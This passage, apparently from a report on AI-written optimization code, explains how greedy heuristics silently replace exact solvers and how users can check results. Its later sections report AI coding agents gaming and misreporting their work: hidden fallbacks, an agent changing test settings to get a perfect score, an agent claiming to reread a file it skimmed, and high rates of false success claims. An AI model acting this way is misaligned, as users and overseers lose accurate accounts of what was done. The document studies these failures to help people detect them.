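The expected answers in a test can also come from the program itself. If someone runs the greedy routine on an amount of 6, gets three coins and writes "expect 3" in the test file, the greedy routine will pass the test and an exact one will fail it. An AI system that writes both a routine and its tests could easily make this mistake.

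Comparing two programs helps only if at least one of them is exact. On the knapsack example, the greedy rule returned 9, and local search starting from that solution also stopped at 9. A user who saw them agree might reasonably but wrongly conclude that 9 was the best value.

### Checks a user can run

The simplest check is brute force, which means trying every possibility on small cases. The three knapsack items form eight sets, so a few lines of code would find the packing worth 14. Twenty items form about a million sets, which a computer can still go through quickly, but 40 items form about a trillion. A user can therefore compare the program with brute force on hundreds of random small cases, and one mismatch proves that the program is not exact.

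Matching the optimum on many tests does not prove that the program is exact, because it may fail only on larger inputs, as it does with the coins of 100 and 101. Tests with a few bulky items are more likely to expose the greedy knapsack rule than tests with many light ones, because the rule loses little when every item is small relative to the capacity.

A relaxation bound can often check the answer to a problem too large for brute force. If a delivery plan costs 102 and a relaxation proves that no plan can cost less than 100, the user knows that at most 2% of the cost is avoidable, whatever method produced the plan. A large gap between the cost and the bound is harder to interpret, because either the answer or the bound may be poor.

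Suppose the knapsack still holds 10 and there are two items, each with a weight of 6 and a value of 9. Only one fits, so 9 is optimal. The relaxation also packs two thirds of the other item, which gives a bound of 15 and a gap of 67%. In the example with A, B and C, a value of 9 had a gap of 62%, although the optimum was 14. Judged by the gap, the optimal answer here therefore looks worse than the earlier answer, which loses more than a third of the optimal value.

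This happens with real solvers too. Gurobi's support article describes runs that have already found the optimum while the reported gap is still 40%. In *solucion gap* (2020), a thread on IBM's user forum, a reply about a gap of 39.34% explains that IBM's CP Optimizer does little work on its bound, which is mostly a by-product of the search for better solutions.

Many exact solvers can start from a known solution, such as the heuristic's answer. If the solver finds a better one, the heuristic fell short, and the user now has the better solution. If it finishes without finding one, it has proved the heuristic's answer optimal, within the solver's tolerance. If it runs out of time, it can still report a bound on the optimum. Gurobi's MIPFocus setting can shift effort from finding solutions to proving optimality or improving the bound. The user can also set a cutoff slightly better than the heuristic's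 value, and Gurobi returns the status CUTOFF if it proves that the optimum is worse than the cutoff.

One CP-SAT setting fixes every variable in the suggested solution at its suggested value. If the suggestion covers all the variables, the solver has nothing left to search and only checks that the heuristic answer is feasible.

This check requires an exact model, which is what the user originally asked for. Someone who can't write one may have to ask the same AI system for it. Still, comparing the two programs can reveal errors in either. If the heuristic finds a valid schedule worth 22 and the exact solver returns 17 as optimal, the model must contain a mistake, such as a needless rule that Ana never works evenings.

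**Proof logs.** An exact solver can have bugs. Cheung and colleagues note that modern integer-programming solvers easily contain several hundred thousand lines of code and occasionally return wrong results, sometimes because of rounding errors. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) calls it unrealistic to guarantee that such an implementation is correct. It is more practical for the solver to write a step-by-step proof, called a certificate, for each problem it solves, which a much simpler program can then check.

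Cheung and colleagues designed a certificate format for this purpose, called VIPR. Each line of a certificate states an inequality and how it follows from earlier ones. For the knapsack, let A, B and C be 1 if the item is packed and 0 if not. The weight limit is 6A + 5B + 5C ≤ 10, and A is at most 1. Two steps then prove that no packing is worth more than 14:

1. Multiply the weight limit by 1.4, multiply A ≤ 1 by 0.6, and add the results. This gives 9A + 7B + 7C ≤ 14.6.
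2. The left side is the value of the packing, which is a whole number, so round the right side down to 14.

Rounding also settles the example with two items of weight 6. Dividing the weight limit by 6 gives at most 1.67 packed items, so at most one item fits and the value is at most 9. When rounding is not enough, a certificate can split the problem into cases, as branch and bound does. It then contains one proof of the bound for the case where an integer variable is at most 0 and another for the case where it is at least 1. Since one of these cases must hold, the bound holds without either assumption.

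Certificates take time and disk space. Cheung and colleagues tested an exact version of SCIP, an academic solver, on 107 problems with a one-hour time limit. It solved 77 without writing certificates and 53 when writing them, partly because certificates worked with only some of its methods for computing bounds. On 39 of the easier problems that it solved both ways, the average time rose from 23 seconds without certificates to 48 with them, and checking a certificate took about 12 seconds. Seventeen runs reached the 10-gigabyte limit for the certificate file. In Pandey's tests on small circuits, checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The typical proof was about a megabyte, but the largest was 301 megabytes and took more than seven minutes to check.

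The solver's developers also have to translate its shortcuts into the few rules the certificate allows. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) does this for two techniques SCIP uses to tighten bounds.

VeriPB is another proof system, for problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) explains how it proves optimality. Once the solver has a solution, the proof adds a constraint requiring a strictly better one. If the constraints then lead to the impossible statement 0 ≥ 1, the solution is optimal. For the knapsack, the new constraint is 9A + 7B + 7C ≥ 15. Combining it with the proof that the same sum is at most 14 gives 0 ≥ 1.

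The checker must be reliable too. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) replaced ambiguous parts of the VIPR specification with an exact logical formula and built a separate checker from it. *PBLean* (2026) checks VeriPB proofs with a program that its developers proved correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It runs that program as compiled code for speed. Pandey avoids this because it requires trusting the compiler as well as Lean's small core.

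A user can ask for a program that outputs a certificate with its answer. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) reproduces such instructions for a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. If the program concludes that none exists, it must write a VeriPB proof, which a separate verified checker tests. The same requirement would expose a greedy knapsack routine that wrongly reported 9 as optimal, because a false claim has no valid proof.

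A valid proof, like a bound, covers only the model as written. Pandey's software at first built the wrong matrix for a cipher called CLEFIA. The internal checks could not detect the error because they tested circuits against that same matrix. It was noticed only because the software's greedy algorithm needed 134 gates, while the published count was 121.

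## Reported cases and the forms they take in code

When a greedy heuristic replaces an exact solver, the substitution is visible in the code even if the output shows no sign of it. Programs that only look exact tend to follow a few patterns.

### Recurring patterns

The simplest pattern is a heuristic written from scratch, with no call to a solver. Suppose a user asks for an integer program that packs the most valuable items within a weight limit, and receives this Python function:

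```python
def solve_knapsack(items, capacity):
    """Solve the knapsack problem as an integer program."""
    packed, room = [], capacity
    by_ratio = sorted(items, key=lambda i: i[2] / i[1], reverse=True)
    for name, weight, value in by_ratio:
        if weight <= room:
            packed.append((name, weight, value))
            room -= weight
    return packed
```

The sentence in triple quotes is a note to readers and doesn't affect what the function does. The rest is the greedy rule that packs item A for a value of 9 when B and C together are worth 14. Searching the file for a solver's name is a quick first check, but finding none doesn't prove the method is inexact, because dynamic programming is exact and doesn't need a solver. A dynamic program would keep a table of the best value for each capacity, while this function keeps only one packing.

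A misleading name can hide a heuristic from anyone who reads only the code that calls it:

```python
def optimal_route(stops, distance):
    route, remaining = [stops[0]], set(stops[1:])
    while remaining:
        best = min(remaining, key=lambda s: distance[route[-1], s])
        route.append(best)
        remaining.remove(best)
    return route  # provably shortest tour
```

This is the nearest-neighbor rule. The call to `min` minimizes only the next leg of the trip, though it makes the function look like it is optimizing. A programmer who uses this function will probably store its result under a name like `optimal_length` and print it as "Optimal length".

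In the third pattern, the program calls a real solver but ignores its status:

```python
solver = cp_model.CpSolver()
solver.parameters.max_time_in_seconds = 10
solver.solve(model)
return [name for name, x in choices.items() if solver.value(x)]
```

The call to `solve` returns a status, which this code never stores. If the solver finishes within ten seconds, the answer is optimal. If it runs out of time with a feasible solution, the function returns that solution in the same form, however far it is from the optimum. The code still runs an exact method, so this isn't strictly a substitution, but the user can't tell whether the search finished. Returning the status and the bound along with the answer would fix that problem.

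A program can also report a real status for the wrong problem. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write solvers by a prescribed method and another language model inspect the code. One task is to cut rolls of material into the widths customers ordered, using as few rolls as possible. There are too many possible cutting patterns to list, so the prescribed method, column generation, starts with a few and adds promising ones. The program then solves an integer program over the patterns collected. Gurobi's "optimal" status means that no combination of those patterns is better, but a pattern outside the collection might save a roll. Some of the agents' programs reported this status as if it covered every pattern. Similarly, a solver given only knapsack items A and B will correctly report 9 as optimal for those two items.

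Other programs that Cheng and colleagues examined contained an exact method, but its search ended after the first step. The stopping test compared an infinite starting bound with itself, and it succeeded because infinity is not greater than infinity. Someone skimming such a program would still see all the parts of an exact method.

### A fallback, step by step

A fallback is code that runs when something else fails. Here it replaces an exact solver with the greedy function above:

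```python
def pack(items, capacity):
    try:
        packed = solve_exactly(items, capacity)
    except Exception:
        packed = solve_knapsack(items, capacity)
    return {"items": [name for name, weight, value in packed],
            "total": sum(value for name, weight, value in packed)}
```

The function `solve_exactly` imports OR-Tools, builds the integer program and returns the packing that CP-SAT finds. The line `except Exception` catches almost any error in these steps. The table shows how the same request, with items A, B and C and a capacity of 10, runs on two computers.

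| Step | OR-Tools is installed | OR-Tools is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The program calls `solve_exactly` | The solver returns B and C | The import raises an error |
| The program reaches `except` | It skips this branch | It drops the error and packs A greedily |
| The program returns its result | `{"items": ["B", "C"], "total": 14}` | `{"items": ["A"], "total": 9}` |

Both results are a list of names and a whole number, and both packings respect the weight limit. The same web page can display either result, and a test that checks only the format and weight will pass on both computers. The items and totals differ, but nothing in either result shows which branch produced it, and a user who sees only the second has nothing to compare it with.

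The AI system may have tested the exact branch on a computer with the solver installed, while the user's server lacks the solver and always runs the greedy branch. A missing or expired solver license has the same effect. A license that covers only small models is worse, because the solver handles the small test problems but the greedy function handles the real one.

If CP-SAT runs out of time without a solution, it returns UNKNOWN instead of raising an error, so a fallback for that case needs an `if` statement. If the programmer writes it as "run the greedy function unless the status is OPTIMAL", the program will also throw away a FEASIBLE solution that may be better than the greedy one.

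Without the `try` and `except` lines, the program would stop with an error message, and the user would know to install the solver. If the user wants an answer in every case, the program could add a third field to the result, such as `"method": "greedy"`, to show that it used the heuristic instead of the solver.

*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes "graceful degradation without disclosure" as a typical fault of such code, along with error handling that hides failures because "a swallowed error looks like continued success". Cheng and colleagues found real fallbacks of this kind, including one that used first-fit decreasing, a greedy rule that sorts items from largest to smallest and puts each into the first container with room. In the experiment described in the next section, the researchers had to explicitly forbid fallbacks and time caps.

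### Reported cases that involve optimization

Individual cases can show that a substitution happened and what led to it, but not how often it happens, because people rarely write about requests that went well and users who never notice the heuristic can't report it. Few dated, first-hand accounts concern optimization, and the closest ones each fail to meet at least one of the three conditions for a silent substitution.

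*On large language models and decision science* (Tafakkori, November 2025) describes asking ChatGPT 5 how to choose items of different weights and values for a backpack with limited capacity. The reply contained two Python functions, a greedy value-per-weight rule for items that can be split and an exact dynamic program for whole items. Neither used a solver. The model did not substitute a heuristic for a requested exact method, although Tafakkori presents the reply as the model first trying a heuristic. The question had named no method, the greedy rule is exact for items that can be split, and the reply explained when to use each function.

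The next reply was worse. Tafakkori asked ChatGPT to run the appropriate routine on simulated data. It listed ten items, chose seven for a capacity of 50 and gave "the maximum total value = 303", although the values of those seven add up to 388. Tafakkori remarks that a non-expert might have been satisfied and stopped there.

Tafakkori found the shortfall by starting a new chat with the same table and asking for code that used FelooPy, a Python tool for optimization models. ChatGPT wrote an integer program that called an exact solver. The code stopped with an error, and once Tafakkori fixed it, the solver returned 429 with the status "Optimal". The dynamic program from the first chat would also return 429 on this table, and even the greedy rule for whole items would reach 416. A weaker algorithm therefore does not explain the 303, which neither function in the first chat's reply would produce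 from the data shown there.

A coding agent can also recommend a greedy method openly. A commit message dated December 12, 2025, in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the repository for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes a change in how the program wraps text. The old algorithm, OptimalFit, looks for the best line breaks across a whole paragraph. The new one, FirstFit, greedily puts as many words as possible on each line. After a user reported that the program hung, Codex identified OptimalFit as the cause and recommended FirstFit. The message names both algorithms and gives the reason for the change, so developers who disagree can object.

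*Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software and prove it correct, includes a case where agents switched to a slower algorithm that still guarantees an optimal answer. The 409-line reference program used the Hungarian algorithm, a fast exact method for assignment problems like the one with the three nurses. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at two effort settings, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each replaced it with 164 lines that try every possible assignment. The rules allowed this, and the new program was easier to prove correct, but it becomes impractically slow as the number of people to assign grows. In five cases of this sort, the agents proved all 250 required properties for their own code, but only 201 for the reference code.

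Adding a heuristic to an exact method often improves it. In *Combinatorial Optimization for All*, Chacón Sartori and Blum (2026) asked five language models to improve ten programs for the traveling salesman problem, one of which used branch and bound. The models' changes included heuristics that give an exact method a good starting tour. Gurobi runs heuristics during branch and bound for the same reason. The validation procedure checked for crashes and invalid tours, so a program could have passed even if a model had changed branch and bound to discard too much of the search and the program had lost its guarantee of optimality.

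Other reports concern errors in the optimization model, which can also make a solver return a poor answer. Timefold's *I vibe-coded an optimization model and my colleagues found all the holes* describes an AI-written model that looked plausible until colleagues who knew the field asked about missing constraints. Timefold sells optimization software, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that such work needs experts. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, sorted the errors in AI-written optimization models into 83 types, 16 of them in the solver code, including unsuitable solver settings and misreported outputs. For the worst AI model they tested, 31.1% of the programs that produced the known optimal value still contained an error.

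### What leads agents to change a task without saying so

A case from another kind of programming suggests why an agent might make this substitution. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) compares two coding agents that built the same test of a signal detector. The instructions called for simulated signals with strengths from 7 to 50, so that some would fall below the detection threshold of 8. Anthropic's Claude Code started at 8 without mentioning it and got a perfect detection rate. Codex followed the instructions and recorded one missed signal, at 7.97. Claude Code's change made its result look better, and the comparison with Codex revealed it. An agent could choose a greedy routine for a similar reason, because the routine always returns a schedule, while an exact solver may run out of time.

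An agent may also consider an implementation that meets a requirement and then commit to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) calls this "specification satisficing". In the paper's example, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to update a partly failed result with new data. It considered applying the data only to the failed fields, as the task required, but before writing any code it chose a different design to keep an error that the task had not asked it to keep. An agent that rejects an integer program because a greedy loop seems good enough would also fit this definition.

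Sometimes the shortcut is visible in the log of an agent's actions. *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* is a user's account of telling Claude to reread a file. Claude replied that it had, but the log showed that it had called the reading tool with a line limit and skipped four-fifths of the file. It had read 30 lines each of the first two times and only 15 the next. A solver's time limit or a fallback in the code would be similarly easy to find.

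A fault in the product around a model can also affect the model's choices. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files on GitHub. Anthropic traced some user complaints from that period to a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, so it worked with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Users had noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

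### False reports of success

Several studies have measured how often agents claim success when they have failed. This evidence concerns reporting rather than optimization, but it is relevant to the third condition, whether anyone tells the user.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the database in simulated customer-service tasks. For example, an agent might announce a $686 refund that the database did not contain. False claims of success made up 45–48% of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani warns that one such domain is not enough to show that the independent check caused the lower rate. In 1,879 failed runs where coding agents recorded their own status, the agents recorded success 75.8% of the time. Those runs used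 older models such as GPT-4o, so the figure may not apply to current ones.

Language models that read the records of the customer-service runs were poor at spotting the false claims. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to take confident closing language as a sign of success. A second AI system may therefore miss a heuristic if it relies on a summary that says "optimal solution found".

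Agents also make false reports when they can see the failure, such as a solver that will not import. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models reported success in 22.8% of baseline responses after a visible failure. For the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% in scenarios that forced a choice and near zero in neutral ones.

Running an agent again doesn't always correct its mistake. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave four models 50 programming tasks, five times each. On some tasks, an agent submitted a fix in all five runs and every fix was wrong. Eight of the tasks went unsolved by any model. An agent that consistently misreads "optimal" as "good" could likewise write a greedy program on every attempt.

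Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real sessions between developers and agents. In a random sample of 435 work reports, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. A separate collection of 339 such claims began with cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the error. In that collection, 69.3% of the claims overstated what the work achieved. *Jas* (2026), an account of a project built with Claude Code, notes that the agent occasionally reported a task as complete when it was only partly implemented.

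Many of the users in Yang and colleagues' cases found the problem because something visibly failed. One agent said it had repaired a database's setup, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors about missing tables. Another reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong place, and the user noticed that the original request still showed conflicts. A greedy roster causes no such error when the hospital uses it.

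One example from the random sample is closer to a silent substitution. An agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button. Both versions show the entries, so a casual test might not reveal the difference. GPT-6 Astra missed it when Yang and colleagues asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. Their detector, which used the same model but checked each claim against the record of the work, found it.

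## A controlled experiment on AI-written combinatorial solvers

An experiment can measure how often AI-written solvers fall short, which reported cases can't. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had three AI models write solvers for the same 100 problems and checked every answer, including whether it was optimal. They mainly wanted to know how an AI model should express a solver and whether it should try to speed up the search. Their results also show where AI-written programs return feasible but suboptimal answers.

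### How the experiment worked

The three AI models were OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. All three developers have since released newer models, so the error rates may not apply to current ones.

Of the 100 problems, 42 require an optimal solution and 58 only a feasible one, as in a number puzzle. Each problem has many instances, which are data sets of different sizes, and one program has to handle them all. The full benchmark, CP-SynC-XL, has 4,577 instances. Wang and colleagues left out those that their reference solver could not solve within 256 seconds, so the main results cover 2,565. An exact method with a good formulation can therefore solve every scored instance within that time.

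Each AI model wrote its solvers in three ways. In plain Python, it could use only the standard library and had to write the whole search itself. With OR-Tools, it stated the variables, constraints and objective in Python and left the search to CP-SAT. In MiniZinc, a language for stating such problems, it wrote only the problem description, which also went to CP-SAT.

The plain Python prompt ruled out solvers, so an AI model that responded with a heuristic was not refusing to use a solver. It could still have written an exact method, such as a dynamic program or its own branch and bound.

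The experiment used two versions of the prompt. One asked only for a correct solver and named no exact method, although for an optimization problem only an optimal answer counted as correct. The other also asked for efficiency. For both kinds of Python program, it told the AI model to "use heuristics whenever possible", to avoid naive exhaustive search as the main approach and to consider random restarts. Although it also asked for valid bounds on optimization problems, a user who sends such a prompt has little reason to complain about getting a heuristic.

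Before scoring, each program ran on a small instance and then on a harder one with a 30-second limit. If it crashed, returned the wrong format or ran out of time, the AI model was given the error and could revise the program, up to four times. Neither run checked whether the answer was correct. A greedy routine that finished in a second would pass, while an exact program that needed 40 seconds would go back for revision. The revisions mostly repaired crashes and format errors. They raised the share of correct answers in plain Python by 1.5 percentage points under the correctness-only prompt and lowered it by 0.2 points under the efficiency prompt.

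### How the verifier detects a suboptimal answer

The new benchmark extends an older one, and *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) explains how the verifier works. Every problem has a reference model, a formulation that the researchers vetted. The verifier fixes the model's variables at the values the program returned and uses a solver to check whether all the constraints can still hold. If they can't, the answer breaks the specification.

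For an optimization problem, the verifier then frees the variables, adds a constraint requiring a strictly better objective value, and runs the solver again. The program's answer was suboptimal if the solver finds a solution, and optimal if the solver proves that none exists. In the knapsack example, the greedy packing A satisfies the weight limit and passes the first test. The second test requires a value above 9, and the greedy answer fails because the solver finds B and C, a packing that passes both tests.

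This method gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so the experiment did not measure how far the suboptimal answers were from the optimum. The verdicts seem reliable, because Song and Cohen found that they agreed almost perfectly with human-written tests on the problems that both covered.

Users don't usually have a vetted reference model, and a checker written by an AI system is a poor replacement. Song and Cohen had five older AI models write checkers for the original benchmark, and these wrongly rejected between 15% and 26% of the correct reference solutions. The instructions also covered only the constraints, so a checker that followed them perfectly would accept a greedy answer.

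### How many answers were correct

The table shows the percentage of all instances that each AI model's programs solved correctly within 256 seconds. The figure in brackets is the percentage of returned answers that passed the verifier.

| Solver and prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python, correctness only | 29.1% (60.9%) | 63.4% (81.2%) | 60.6% (85.6%) |
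| Plain Python, efficiency too | 29.5% (51.9%) | 63.0% (80.7%) | 64.0% (84.1%) |
| OR-Tools, correctness only | 43.9% (83.9%) | 70.2% (89.3%) | 71.6% (87.8%) |
| OR-Tools, efficiency too | 36.5% (67.8%) | 71.1% (88.7%) | 72.2% (88.7%) |
| MiniZinc, correctness only | 30.0% (88.8%) | 52.2% (92.4%) | 54.4% (92.5%) |
| MiniZinc, efficiency too | 26.9% (83.3%) | 54.1% (90.6%) | 50.8% (89.1%) |

Under the correctness-only prompt, GPT-5.3-Codex's plain Python programs returned an answer for 78.1% of instances and a correct answer for 63.4%, so almost one in five returned answers was wrong. Most of the instances without an answer timed out, which a user would notice.

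Every AI model solved the most instances with OR-Tools. The models' MiniZinc programs returned answers less often, but a larger share of those answers passed. Both tools used CP-SAT for the search, so Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in correct answers to the AI models' weaker command of MiniZinc. The MiniZinc answers may have passed more often partly because they were for easier instances.

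Most wrong answers violated the specification. In plain Python under the correctness-only prompt, 82% to 86% of each AI model's wrong answers failed when the verifier substituted them into the reference model. OR-Tools programs also produced answers that violated the specification. Wang and colleagues examined 750 of these programs' rejected answers by hand, drawn from the 12 problems with the most rejections.

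In 38% of these cases, the main fault was a missing constraint. The AI model had translated most of a long description but omitted a rule or two, so CP-SAT found a correct optimum for the wrong problem. In another 16%, the AI model treated the task as a more familiar one. In the traveling purchaser problem, for example, a buyer collects goods from several markets and may skip cities, but GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required a tour of every city, as in the traveling salesman problem. A further 10% came from misread codes in the data, such as a 0 that meant a free move but that GPT-5.3-Codex interpreted as no move at all.

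The remaining 36% came from unclear output formats, which are partly the benchmark's fault. In a problem about matching kidney donors with patients, all three AI models marked an unmatched pair by pointing it to itself, which the verifier rejected. A human reader might have accepted some of these answers, so the pass rates in the table probably understate the quality of the code.

### Where the suboptimal answers came from

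Wang and colleagues also counted the answers that were feasible but suboptimal. These are the counts under the correctness-only prompt, from the 2,565 scored instances:

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 87 | 55 | 28 |
| OR-Tools | 68 | 19 | 0 |

The AI models produced these answers without being asked for speed. The paper describes suboptimal answers as essentially absent when CP-SAT does the search, but that is true only of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the three AI models, plain Python produced 170 suboptimal answers and OR-Tools produced 87.

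Suboptimal answers have different causes in OR-Tools and plain Python. CP-SAT finds the optimum of the formulation it is given, so a suboptimal answer from an OR-Tools program means that the formulation was too strict. The needless rule that Ana never works evenings had the same effect on the nurse schedule. Wang and colleagues trace the suboptimal answers in plain Python to incomplete searches that stopped at a feasible solution. A greedy or local-search routine would produce the same fault.

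The 55 suboptimal answers from GPT-5.3-Codex are about 2% of the instances, or 3% of its answers that satisfied every constraint. The rate on optimization problems alone must be higher, because these totals include problems that have no objective. A user who checked the constraints could catch most of the other wrong answers, but not the suboptimal ones, because they satisfy every constraint.

A few problems account for most of the suboptimal answers. The largest source was cyclic bandwidth, which requires numbering the points of a network around a circle so that connected points get numbers close together. Plain Python programs gave 83 wrong answers to this problem, 32 of them from GPT-5.3-Codex, and Wang and colleagues attribute these mainly to incomplete search. Each AI model wrote only one final program per problem for each combination of language and prompt, so one bad program can produce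 dozens of wrong answers, and 55 suboptimal answers reflect far fewer than 55 separate decisions to use a heuristic.

The DeepSeek figures are also less certain than the others. The paper's breakdown lists 739 wrong answers for DeepSeek in plain Python, but the paper's main results imply about 480. For the other two AI models, the totals in the breakdown match the main results.

Other hand-written programs failed in a way that is easier to detect. In the perfect square problem, a program must fit a set of smaller squares into a large one without overlaps. GPT-5.3-Codex's program searched for up to a fixed number of steps and, if the search failed, placed every square in the same corner. With more than 34 squares, it skipped the search. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a similar fallback for a chess puzzle, with a code comment to "hope for the best". Wang and colleagues attribute about 330 wrong answers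 to such placeholders. These had the same format as real solutions, but a simple check of the constraints would expose them, since squares placed in the same corner overlap.

### What asking for efficiency changed

For the two stronger AI models, the efficiency prompt changed the share of correct answers by at most 3.6 percentage points. With every problem weighted equally, GPT-5.3-Codex improved in all three languages, by 1.2 to 2.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.2 points in plain Python and lost about one point in each of the other two. DeepSeek-V3.2 got worse in all three by this measure, with the largest loss, 6.6 points, in OR-Tools.

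The programs did not get much faster either. In plain Python and OR-Tools, the median speed hardly changed, and 40% to 63% of the instances that both versions solved took longer under the efficiency prompt. MiniZinc gained the most, because the extra constraints and search instructions sometimes gave CP-SAT useful information.

Research on ordinary code has also found mixed effects. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) compares three methods for getting an AI model to write faster programs. On one set of tasks, the model passed the tests 85.6% of the time without any of these methods. Two of the methods lowered this to 77.1% and 63.6%, while the third raised it to 87.3%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, concludes that no single efficiency prompt works across settings.

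Wang and colleagues use the term "heuristic trap" for cases where a request for efficiency leads an AI model to add shortcuts that make its program less correct. By comparing the two versions of each program, they found six recurring patterns:

| Pattern under the efficiency prompt | Language | Share of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete search replaces or joins a complete one | Plain Python | 16.2% |
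| Bounds that the AI model never proved | OR-Tools | 13.5% |
| An equivalent formulation that is harder to search | OR-Tools | 4.0% |
| A solution from a separate heuristic, given to the solver | OR-Tools | 19.5% |
| An assumed optimum replaces the objective | MiniZinc | 0.7% |
| Large amounts of redundant constraints | MiniZinc | 29.1% |

A script found these patterns by searching the code for typical features. The percentages show how often the features appeared, whether or not they did harm.

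The pattern closest to greedy substitution occurred in plain Python, and Wang and colleagues call it "silent loss of completeness". Under the efficiency prompt, some programs used local search, random restarts or a cap on the number of steps instead of a complete search, and did not report that the guarantee of completeness was gone. The number of GPT-5.3-Codex programs with random restarts rose from zero to five.

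The script flagged a program that used one of these incomplete techniques if the correctness-only version used none of them or had a complete method that the new version dropped. This rule can flag too many programs, because exact solvers also use local search. It can also miss some. For example, a related scan found no random choices in any of GPT-5.3-Codex's plain Python programs, although one of the paper's examples makes its moves at random. The 16.2% is therefore a rough estimate of how often the guarantee disappeared.

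The script flagged 48 of 297 programs, 23 of them from DeepSeek-V3.2. Compared with the correctness-only versions, seven of the 48 lost at least five percentage points of correct answers and eight gained at least that much. An incomplete search can easily score better than an exact one because an exact program that runs out of time scores nothing, while a local search that happens to reach the optimum gets full marks without proving that its answer is optimal. Caps on the number of steps had the worst results, with five of the 12 DeepSeek-V3.2 programs that used them losing accuracy.

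The paper's main example of this pattern is the anti-magic square. The task is to fill a grid with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, making the totals of the rows, columns and diagonals all different and consecutive. Under the correctness-only prompt, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that tried every arrangement in the small case and otherwise swapped random cells. Under the efficiency prompt, its program had no exhaustive search and chose 85% of its swaps from lines with unsuitable totals. These swaps can improve a grid quickly but then leave the search stuck, and the share of correct answers fell from 82.6% to 8.7%.

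Both versions used local search for all but the small case, so the new choice of swaps probably did more damage than losing the exhaustive search. The anti-magic square problem also has no objective to optimize. A grid either satisfies the rules or doesn't, and anyone can check by adding up its lines.

**Shortcuts in solver programs.** The paper's other detailed examples come from OR-Tools and MiniZinc. The table lists five cases in which GPT-5.3-Codex's efficiency version scored very differently from its correctness-only version. Only two are optimization problems.

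| Problem | What it asks for | Language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-magic square | Any feasible grid | Plain Python | 82.6% → 8.7% |
| Numberlink | Any feasible set of paths | MiniZinc | 100% → 0% |
| Knight's tour | Any feasible tour | OR-Tools | 6.7% → 56.7% |
| Bus drivers | The fewest shifts | MiniZinc | 75% → 8.3% |
| Printing templates | The fewest pressings | OR-Tools | 100% → 43% |

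In the bus-driver problem, which Curtis proposed for a public library of test problems, a program must cover each piece of work exactly once, using as few shifts from a list as possible. The data include a lower bound on the number of shifts. GPT-5.3-Codex's correctness-only version had the solver minimize the number of shifts, starting from the bound. In the final revision of its efficiency version, the model fixed the number at the bound and deleted the objective. In a code comment, it called the bound the "known optimal cardinality", meaning the known smallest number of shifts.

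If the bound is 10 shifts but the true minimum is 12, the new program searches for a roster with exactly 10 and finds none, which is why it failed on most instances. It could not have returned a suboptimal roster, however, because a feasible roster that matches a valid lower bound is always optimal. A program that fixed the number too high, at 13 shifts for example, could return a feasible roster with no indication that 12 were enough.

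Wang and colleagues report that replacing the objective in this way reduced the share of correct answers by 33.4 percentage points on average, the largest drop of the six patterns. But this average covers only two programs, and almost all of the drop came from the bus-driver program.

Wang and colleagues' explanation of the printing case is doubtful. The task is to arrange designs on printing templates and fill all the orders with as few pressings as possible. GPT-5.3-Codex replaced the solver's own minimization with repeated guesses at the total number of pressings. For each guess, it limited each design's output to its order plus the total number of spare copies. They write that this limit can exclude the optimum. But if 100 pressings of nine copies each produce 900 copies and the orders add up to 850, only 50 copies are spare, so a design with an order of 200 can't exceed 250 unless another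 order goes unfilled. If every order must be filled, the limit is valid, and the drop may have another cause, such as a slower search.

A heuristic can help a solver, as in the knight's tour problem, where a knight must visit every square of a chessboard once and return to its starting square. GPT-5.3-Codex first looked for a tour with Warnsdorff's rule, a greedy method that moves the knight to the square with the fewest onward moves, and then forced CP-SAT to follow the tour it found. This was safe because any feasible tour is a correct answer.

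The same code would be dangerous in an optimization problem, because if a program fixed every variable at a greedy solution, CP-SAT would return that solution with the status OPTIMAL. Wang and colleagues warn that fixing variables this way can exclude the optimum. Most programs with this pattern only gave CP-SAT a hint, which is not binding.

Numberlink, a puzzle about connecting pairs of numbers with paths, had the largest drop. GPT-5.3-Codex expanded a 40-line MiniZinc description to 156 lines by adding constraints that were supposed to help. The expanded model was too large for CP-SAT to load in time on four of the six instances, a failure that a user would notice immediately.

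### How checks and proofs can make shortcuts safer

Wang and colleagues recommend that AI models focus on stating the problem and that users test any search shortcuts separately. Two other projects took a similar approach and got better results.

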